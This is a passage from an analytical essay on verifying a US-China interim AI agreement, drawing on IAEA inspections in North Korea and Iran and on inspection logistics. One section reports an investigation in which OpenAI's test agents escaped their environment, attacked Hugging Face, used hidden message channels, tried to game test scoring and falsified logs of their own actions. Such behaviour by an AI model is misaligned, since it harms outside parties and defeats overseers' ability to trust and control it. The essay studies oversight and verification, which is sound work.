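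The IAEA had no money set aside for its mission in North Korea. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, put the cost at €1.7 million for 2007 and €2.2 million for 2008 in his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2007). He asked governments to pay, and argued that the agency needed a reserve for unexpected work. The European Union, Japan and the United States pledged or provided funds, according to the IAEA (2009). An AI verification body would probably cost much more, but it could face the same problem if it had to raise money after governments had agreed to send it.

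North Korea continued to use access as leverage. In September 2008, during an argument with Washington over how to verify a new declaration, it made the inspectors remove their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. It let them return in October, after the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The final break followed a rocket launch and had nothing to do with the frozen plants. VOA's *US Nuclear Experts Leave North Korea* reports that North Korea expelled the inspectors after the UN condemned the launch of 5 April 2009. They left within two days of receiving notice.

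### What Iran halted under the Joint Plan of Action

Iran's interim deal was more complicated because its enrichment plants kept running. In November 2013 Iran agreed to the Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The plan was to last six months from 20 January 2014, and the parties could renew it by mutual consent.

Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% uranium-235. It had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20%, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. It diluted half of this stock to 5% or less and converted the rest into an oxide, which could not be put straight back into centrifuges. It also agreed not to expand its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and not to fuel or finish a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. It could still enrich to 5% if it converted the newly produced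 material to oxide.

These limits took more work to check than sealed doors. Cameras already filmed the enrichment halls, but inspectors had to visit to see the recordings. The Joint Plan let them visit every day, which left Iran little time to misuse a declared plant before inspectors noticed. It also gave them access to workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. The IAEA expected its inspection effort in Iran to roughly double. It estimated the cost for the six months at about €6 million, about €5.5 million of which would have to come from voluntary contributions.

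The IAEA could expand its inspections quickly because it had inspected Iran for years and already had people, cameras and records there. Iran also had a financial reason to cooperate, because the other governments released $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in instalments, some of them only after the IAEA confirmed that the dilution of enriched uranium was on schedule.

In November 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a newer model of centrifuge for the first time. Iran had promised to limit its centrifuge research to what it was already doing, so the parties could argue over whether this was a breach. A promise to halt all centrifuge work would have left no room for that argument. American officials raised the matter and said that Iran had stopped.

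Six months was too short for the main negotiations. The parties extended the Joint Plan to November 2014, then to June 2015, and then by a few days at a time until they reached the final deal on 14 July. The interim limits stayed in force until that deal took effect on 16 January 2016, almost two years after they began. Anyone planning a three-month AI agreement should expect to extend it, and should fund and staff the inspections for longer than three months.

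### Breakout time and the 2015 deal

Since the Cold War, arms controllers have used "breakout" to mean a state's sudden move beyond a treaty's limits. In the Iran talks, American officials quantified this as "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. The usual benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. No one has yet found as firm a threshold for dangerous AI.

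Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate in April 2014 that Iran's breakout time was about two months. In 2015 the White House put it at two to three months and said the new deal would extend it to at least a year for a decade. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium from about 10,000 to 5,060 and the stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms.

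A simple calculation gives similar figures. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), so that:

breakout time in years ≈ SWU still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

Iran's basic centrifuge performed about 0.8 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year. Before the deal, Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium and needed only about 1,300 SWU to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, which 10,000 centrifuges could supply in about two months. Under the deal, its stock was too small for one bomb, so it would have had to start mostly with natural uranium. That would have taken roughly 4,200 SWU, or about a year's output from 5,060 centrifuges.

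Breakout time understates how long Iran would have needed to build a bomb, because it leaves out the months or longer needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. The estimate is also based on Iran's known plants, so it would be too long if Iran used a secret one. The 2015 deal therefore extended monitoring to uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, to make it harder for Iran to supply a secret plant.

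President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

Inspectors lost part of their view of Iran's nuclear programme well before it was bombed. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra access it had granted under the 2015 deal. Cameras continued to film its centrifuge workshops, but Iran kept the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran was making. The IAEA could still track declared uranium,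 and inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. They have never seen it, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

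After the strikes, Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged sites and did not provide the special report it owed on what had happened to its uranium. After an agreement in Cairo that September, it let them visit undamaged facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites. In September 2026, inspectors could visit the Bushehr power plant but not the places where they needed to look for enriched uranium.

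The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. It could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The 440.9 kilograms could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA could no longer confirm that Iran's declared material was still in peaceful use. As with the gaps in Iraq's records, this does not prove that Iran is building a weapon. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

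Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss restarting inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). The agency insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied the same day that this amounted to blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in gradual, technical steps.

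### Why a broken record cannot simply be resumed

If inspectors weighed a container last year and its seal is still intact, they can rely on last year's figure without measuring the material again. Once they lose track of the container, new seals and cameras can show only what happens after they are installed. To restore the old record, inspectors must find the material, measure it again and account for any difference.

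If inspectors returned to Iran and recovered all 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, they could largely restore the uranium record, because they know how much Iran had before the strikes. If they recovered only 400 kilograms, the rest might be under rubble, have leaked from damaged containers or be in a secret store. Inspectors have no comparable total for the centrifuges that Iran made after 2021, so even a complete count of the machines Iran presents could not show whether it has kept others back.

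By the time inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, after an absence of four and a half years, North Korea had altered the reprocessing plant and added equipment for turning plutonium into metal. It said further work on the metal had taken place elsewhere. The inspectors could seal the equipment but could not establish how much plutonium had already left the site.

Even a short gap in inspections could matter for AI. At the rate used earlier for H100 chips, a site with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. If a government shut inspectors out for a week, they could find every chip in place when they returned, but they could not tell from the count whether someone had trained a model and copied its weights to another site.

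### What the freezes bought

North Korea's first freeze kept Yongbyon from producing new plutonium for eight years. It also ended work on two larger reactors, which North Korea never completed. By one American estimate, they could have helped it produce enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. This was a large gain, even though the freeze missed the enrichment programme and did not establish how much plutonium North Korea already had. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that American intelligence thought North Korea had probably already made at least one weapon.

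Halting oil shipments to North Korea in 2002 may have been a natural response to its secret enrichment, but the United States also lost the part of the deal that inspectors could verify. The parties to an AI agreement could face the same choice if one side discovered that the other had a hidden cluster while its declared data centres remained switched off. They could reduce the risk by agreeing beforehand on penalties short of ending the agreement.

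The second freeze lasted less than two years and began after North Korea had tested a bomb, but it did produce new information. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records, and American analysts reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages.

Iran's interim deal achieved more than North Korea's freeze, and in less time. It gave negotiators the 20 months they needed and removed the material closest to weapons grade, so Iran could not have regained its old position just by expelling the inspectors. North Korea's used fuel stayed in the country in canisters, ready for reprocessing. An AI developer that only paused training would be closer to North Korea's position, because it would still have its chips, its staff and its latest model's weights, and could resume work within days.

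## What are AI companies already letting outsiders check?

In 2026 several American AI companies voluntarily let outside researchers read internal records, test unreleased models and question staff, before anyone had agreed on standards for such work. The best-documented case is an investigation at OpenAI by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, after OpenAI's models attacked another company. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies, and on 29 September six companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with external auditors.

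### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could exploit software flaws. The agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let three outsiders study what the agents had done. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

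METR and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and METR's team started work that evening. The plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited the team back for two more two-day visits. METR published its findings on 26 August. Like the OPCW in Syria, METR could start quickly because it already existed and knew how to do the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

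The team could investigate only seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI also fixed the period, from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's planned repairs. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated shortly before the visit that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* objects that OpenAI dictated the terms. OpenAI did dictate the scope and dates, but it was more flexible about records.

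The researchers concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. In at least 96 cases, an agent also falsified part of the record of its own actions, though every falsification the team found was a small trial.

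METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could state whether the cuts mattered, and it wrote that they did not affect its conclusions except where noted. It also acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It said this worry influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its findings. Any inspector who needs the host's invitation to return has this conflict of interest, even if the host pays nothing.

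### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI chose which records to give the researchers, much as a state chooses what to declare to inspectors. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. By the end of the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries.

On its second visit, the team tested these records against each other by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the agent's transcript for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of messages. It then supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.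 In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 99 to an agent in the set. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been about 4%.

Inspectors could use the same low-effort test on an AI company's register of computing jobs, by picking jobs at random from another record and looking for them in the register. But the test cannot reveal activity missing from both records. At OpenAI, the agents had also communicated through other channels. The company did not copy the message board until 20 July, and METR could not rule out that agents had altered it before then.

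The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model overlooked data, reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist, and often accepted the agents' own view of their conduct. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. METR found no case of the model lying but was not confident it would have noticed one. The researchers also could not question the main model involved in the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

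The researchers started work within hours of the agreement, but they did not have a nearly complete set of transcripts until 17 days later, even though their host wanted them to succeed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The terms of the arrangements made so far vary, even within one company.

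| Arrangement | Outsiders | Time | What the company may keep out of public reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | 2 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary |
| METR investigates the Hugging Face attack | 3 | Six days between 29 July and 16 August 2026 | Any non-public information, but METR may say whether the cuts matter |
| METR works inside Anthropic | 6 | From October 2026 | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture |
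| Apollo Research works inside OpenAI | 6 | Four months, under an agreement of 16 November 2026 | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |

The monitoring test was the most restrictive. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, and their company-issued devices never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a private 61-page report and said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. The director of the Sinai mission, by contrast, went back to check that a violation had been corrected.

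Anthropic has offered the widest access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, and METR may comment publicly on anything the company asks it to remove. Other evaluators get less access. For instance, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic compares METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, although a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot send its inspectors away.

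Independence also depends on money. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory if they have other significant business with it. METR reports that donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August, so it can afford to refuse payment, but smaller groups may not be able to.

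OpenAI's November agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He seems to be right, because OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, and an employee would normally have broader access.

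Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that models have not tried to do so inside the company. Both are claims that something did not happen, so Apollo's confidence will depend on how much it can search. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

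Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Interviews work badly if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking.

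It is too early to judge what the embedded evaluators can find. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but the reviews assess a document that Anthropic wrote. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will not end until 2027.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September extends the idea of outside checks to more companies but specifies much less. President Trump signed the one-page text with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

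1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

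Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, as the National Law Review explains. It also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone will publish the results. It gives a board committee no instructions for handling a serious problem that the auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories accept that turning the four steps into law may make sense later. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

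CNA lists the dates that the White House announced on 3 December for some of these steps. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

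The companies will have had 93 days from signing the accord to hiring an auditor, about the length of a three-month interim agreement. The auditors may start a month before the minimum standards are in place. They could use that month to learn how a company works, but they could not report whether it meets the standards. Since each company sets its own internal standards, six favourable audits might reflect six different levels of safety. According to Zvi, OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If the agreements do fulfil them, a company can comply by choosing its own evaluators and negotiating with them what they will examine.

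### Why a rival state is a different host

OpenAI and Anthropic invited organisations they already knew, under terms they had negotiated, and could decline to invite them again. Outside scrutiny might also benefit the companies by reassuring customers and weakening the case for regulation. Under an agreement between the United States and China, some inspectors might come from the rival government or answer to it, so each government could be letting a competitor see work it considers vital to its own security.

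Companies fear that even evaluators they have chosen could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A state intelligence service would probably try harder than these attackers did to break into a body that held both countries' secrets.

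Companies let evaluators see this much partly because the evaluators may pass on little of it. In its investigation, METR learned details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, but OpenAI removed them from the published report, along with some figures on the length of the transcripts. Inspectors checking a cap on training compute would need similar information, and they would have to tell the other government whether the cap had been kept. Managed access might let them report only a yes or no, but the other government would then have to trust their judgement without seeing the figures.

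The evaluators examine how models behave and whether a company's controls work. They do not count a country's AI chips, add up training compute or search for undeclared data centres, which are the checks that matter most for a cap or a halt. In the Hugging Face investigation, the host also supplied the premises, the records and the AI model that read them. A government might accept such evidence from one of its own companies but would have little reason to accept it from a rival.

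Even if a company were willing to admit foreign inspectors, its government could still refuse to let them in. The American arrangements are better evidence of what a national verification body could do than of what foreign inspectors could do. A national body could use METR's test for missing records and Anthropic's rules on publication, and if it had legal powers, it would not need a company's invitation.

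## How could an AI verification body be set up in weeks?

The United States and China could probably have inspectors in their largest declared data centres about three weeks after signing an interim agreement, but only if both had prepared beforehand. The closest precedent is UNMOVIC, which took 19 days to resume inspections in Iraq, after nearly three years of planning. The American agency for the INF Treaty, which started with no staff, took 168 days. Each government can hire people, buy equipment and draft forms by itself, but it needs the other's agreement to get its inspectors legal protection in the other country and to use their cameras there. Reaching those agreements would probably cause most of the delay.

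### A crisis timetable and a staged one

*The Scramble*, an essay published in September 2026, predicts that two to four weeks of bargaining would lead to about three months of interim checks. The US government would act mainly through executive powers and rely on tools it already trusts, such as satellites, spies and inspections. AI companies would sign a voluntary charter on what they will not do and how they will prove it. Congress and other countries would join later, when the parties negotiate a durable deal. The timetable includes no time for creating an inspectorate, so any delay in setting one up would shorten the period of checking. If the first team arrived after 67 days, as UNSCOM's did, about three weeks of the agreement would remain.

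The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts preparation before limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe six stages without dates and call them "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Research on verification begins.
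2. Officials set up secure channels. Each year the two governments confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of data centres, and they announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying what chips are doing.
4. The limits and the body that checks them take effect.
5. Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
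6. They build it safely.

Under this plan, each side would know a good deal about the other's data centres before it gave anything up. That is safer than improvising, but a crisis might come during stage one. Governments can reconcile the two timetables by treating the first three stages as preparation that they can start now and cut short if necessary. The US-China channel for AI incidents resembles part of stage two, but its published terms include no exchange of information about data centres.

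Some of the MIRI draft's deadlines are too long for an interim deal. Parties would have 120 days to list all but their smallest clusters and move them into declared facilities, so the list could arrive a month after a three-month agreement expired. Scher and colleagues also mention a faster option, in which parties deal with sites of more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips. As a partial remedy, each party could hand over an encrypted list of all its known sites at signature and release the key to each entry later. This would prevent a party from removing a site after seeing how the inspections went, though it could still leave one off the original list.

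### Who should inspect?

The parties could inspect each other, create a new international inspectorate, or place a unit inside an existing organisation such as the IAEA. At a research sprint held by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in April 2026, two teams studied past practice using the centre's database of 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015.

According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, states inspect each other under 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, while institutions do the inspecting under 47.4% of those in multilateral treaties. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, split the multilateral figure into two types of institution. Their numbers look different but fit together:

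| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| A body created by the agreement, or an existing outside body | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%), of which 10 use a new body and 8 an existing one |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

The multilateral counts follow from the published percentages. The teams give different totals for the agreements that the 99 mechanisms come from (33 or 31) and do not explain why. This does not affect the percentages, which are shares of the mechanisms.

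The figures describe what governments chose, not whether the inspections worked. Governments may have chosen mutual inspection because it suited two rivals with large intelligence services, or because they could not agree on anyone else to do the inspecting. An agreement with many provisions counts several times, so the 99 mechanisms are not independent choices. Failed negotiations left no mechanisms to count, so the control posts that diplomats argued over from 1958 do not appear. None of these treaties dealt with something an inspector could steal by copying a file.

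Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carry out nine of the 13 mechanisms for checking suspected violations. They conclude that institutional credibility matters, though 13 is a small number. States may also leave a right to inspect unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not invoked formal challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. They therefore want an AI treaty to trigger some inspections automatically when monitoring shows an anomaly, so that no government has to make the accusation.

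Mutual inspection is practical for a three-month agreement between two countries because each government already has vetted staff, a payroll and secure communications, and neither has to negotiate a common director or pay scale. But every inspector works for a rival, so the host will suspect espionage and outsiders may doubt the findings.

A new inspectorate would be more credible to other countries than a unit hosted by an existing organization, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend one for a multilateral treaty. But it would have to compete for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hosted unit could use its host's contracts, accounts and perhaps legal immunities, but the host's member states would have to approve the work, and its existing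 inspectors would know little about AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues oppose giving the job to the IAEA.

Mutual inspection therefore looks best for the first months, with a small joint office to receive declarations and keep records. The MIRI draft would similarly create a Coalition Technical Body, under a council initially made up of the United States and China, and have each country run its own verification effort as well. Other countries could join the joint office once there is time to negotiate their role.

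### A planning sequence

The sequence below assumes mutual inspection and a three-month agreement. Its two declaration deadlines come from the faster option in the MIRI draft.

| | Before a deal | From signature to first inspection | First three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Draft a short list of claims to check | Sign the list and name the first sites | Add claims or sites by agreement |
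| Legal authority and immunities | Draft access orders, company consents and a letter on inspectors' rights | Exchange letters and issue the orders | Prepare legislation for a longer deal |
| Money | Reserve enough for six months | Release it at signature | Budget for an extension |
| Recruitment and vetting | Clear and train staff; exchange names if possible | Approve names and issue visas | Rotate staff and fill gaps |
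| Equipment | Buy simple tools in duplicate | Let the host examine them | Install seals and cameras |
| Declaration forms | Try them on domestic sites | Declare sites above 100,000 H100s by day 10 | Declare those above 10,000 by day 40 |
| Site access | Rehearse visits at home | Agree on routes, escorts and covered areas | Add short-notice visits |
| Handling of data | Build an offline store | Agree on who may read what | Check access records |
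| Suspected breach | Draft rules on evidence and responses | Appoint a joint commission | Use it, starting with small disputes |

#### Before a deal

IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government use its existing dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together to build technical capacity for verification. Scher and colleagues suggest work that needs no foreign partner, such as mapping where AI chips are and funding trial verification projects that use satellite data and public sources.

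The number of people needed is manageable. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five employees, to cover shifts and leave. If each country kept two inspectors on duty at each of ten sites in the other country, it would need about 100 inspectors, plus escorts for the other side's teams. The INF agency found about 200 inspectors and escorts in its first two months. Employing the two countries' 200 inspectors for six months, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $50 million, which either government could afford. The money should be available on the day the agreement is signed, which didn't happen for the IAEA in North Korea.

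Few experienced arms inspectors understand AI clusters, so teams would also need data centre engineers. Some AI company staff might volunteer. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. But admitting an engineer who recently worked for a competitor is risky, so vetting should cover commercial ties as well as links to intelligence services. Inspectors could also agree not to join a rival laboratory for a fixed period afterwards.

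Governments can also test the forms that data centre operators would fill in. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. One proposed equivalent is a confidential hardware inventory for each data centre, covering chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no central body yet has the power to demand it. But a government could ask a few domestic operators to fill in a trial form and find out which questions they misunderstand. The first version could be much shorter, asking only for the site's location, its owner, the number and type of chips, the power supply, and which halls are switched off.

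Krawec is more optimistic about a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and shipping information, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The IAEA has a similar internal system that collects new items twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. Inspectors could compare the first declarations with such a database and ask about sites that appear in only one.

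#### From signature to the first inspection

Almost everything else has to wait for the mandate, because the parties cannot settle what inspectors may carry or which rooms they need to enter until they decide which claims to check. The body could prepare much faster for a mandate to confirm that certain halls are switched off than for one that also covered research.

Inspectors next need legal protection and the right to enter buildings. Governments can grant them immunity from arrest and protection for their papers in an exchange of letters, like the one that held up the first teams in Iraq. But most of the buildings belong to companies, and a promise from the White House isn't enough by itself to let inspectors into a private data centre. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. There would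 be no time to pass such a law in a crisis. The quickest substitute is probably for companies to consent in writing beforehand, perhaps in the charter that *The Scramble* proposes. Beijing can probably order access more easily than Washington can.

The parties can approve people and equipment at the same time, but failure to approve either could stop the first visit. A host that may reject individual inspectors could reject all of them, so the parties should approve a larger pool than they need. Inspectors could bring two identical cameras, let the host choose one to take apart, and use the other, since whoever prepared the cameras could not have known which one the host would open. If the host still objected, inspectors would need a manual method, as they did at Votkinsk.

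Inspections can begin before the body has a complete national declaration, permanent offices or working cameras. The OPCW began in Syria with a preliminary list. Governments shouldn't wait for any of these before allowing a visit to the biggest sites, since intelligence services probably already know where those sites are.

#### The first three months

Inspectors should begin by recording what is at each site. Two rules in the MIRI draft would help keep that record accurate. Parties would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and they would count broken or surplus chips as working until officials had certified their destruction. The second rule would prevent the problem Iraq created by destroying weapons without witnesses. The draft's 90-day interval for updating the record is too long here, since a three-month deal might end before the first update. Weekly reports of changes would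 be more useful.

The parties should decide by about day 60 whether to extend the agreement. If they waited until the last week, inspectors might have to remove their seals and go home while negotiators were still talking, and would then lose continuity of knowledge.

### Managed access to one data centre

Suppose an American company declares 20,000 H100s in two halls. The chips in the first hall run a model that answers customers' questions, and those in the second are switched off. Four Chinese inspectors have to confirm the number of chips and check that the second hall is idle. They do not need to know which model is running in the first hall, who uses it or how it works.

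| | Inspectors may | The host may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bring | Paper forms, measuring tools, numbered seals and a camera that the host has examined | Phones, laptops, radios and storage devices |
| See | Both halls, the racks, power and network connections, and exits large enough for a server | Screens, customer names, code and model files |
| Record | Chip counts, rack positions, seal numbers and photographs that both sides have reviewed | Sound, login details and close-ups of unrelated equipment |
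| Take away | A signed report and the approved photographs | Data, storage devices and hardware samples |

Before the visit, the host logs out of terminals, covers screens and removes labels that identify customers. It keeps stored copies of the weights encrypted in a locked room. The hall of running servers is harder to protect, because the chips hold the model while they run it. Inspectors should not touch a server or plug anything into it. They choose which racks to inspect, and the host's technicians open them. Guards search everyone on the way in and out, because a pocket-sized storage drive could hold a valuable part of a model.

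The host may cover something that inspectors want to see, but it must then answer their question in another way. If it covers ten cabinets in the idle hall, for example, inspectors could pick two for the technicians to open and could seal the other eight. Without this duty, the host could declare half the building secret, and inspectors would learn very little from the visit.

The MIRI draft calls for serial numbers where they are available, which would make it harder to count the same chip at two sites. But serial numbers from a Chinese data centre could also help American officials trace chips that had arrived despite export controls, so China would have good reason to withhold them even if it was keeping to the AI agreement. Inspectors could instead attach their own numbered seals, which would still show whether anyone had moved the servers.

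At the end of the visit, both teams review the notes and photographs and sign two copies of the report. If they disagree about a photograph, they can lock it in a safe at the site under both sides' seals until a joint commission decides. They could treat a suspicious piece of hardware the same way. This protects the host's secrets but prevents inspectors from sending a chip to their own laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues judge that this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A first visit under managed access would fall well short of it.

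Stricter checks would require more access. For medium-sized training runs, which the MIRI draft permits with approval, inspectors would examine the code and data under supervision. The host would log their access and guard against copying, and inspectors could not remove storage devices or data. But the Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and it would have to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Read literally, these rules could give each country the other's new models. An interim agreement should keep model weights at the host's site and let inspectors report only whether a check succeeded.

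Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence data centres and rely more on automated methods there. That concession may be necessary to get either government to sign, but automated methods are the least mature, and a government that wanted to cheat would naturally put its forbidden project in such a building. An interim agreement could at least require each side to state how many sites it is withholding and how much power they draw.

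### Who decides that someone has cheated?

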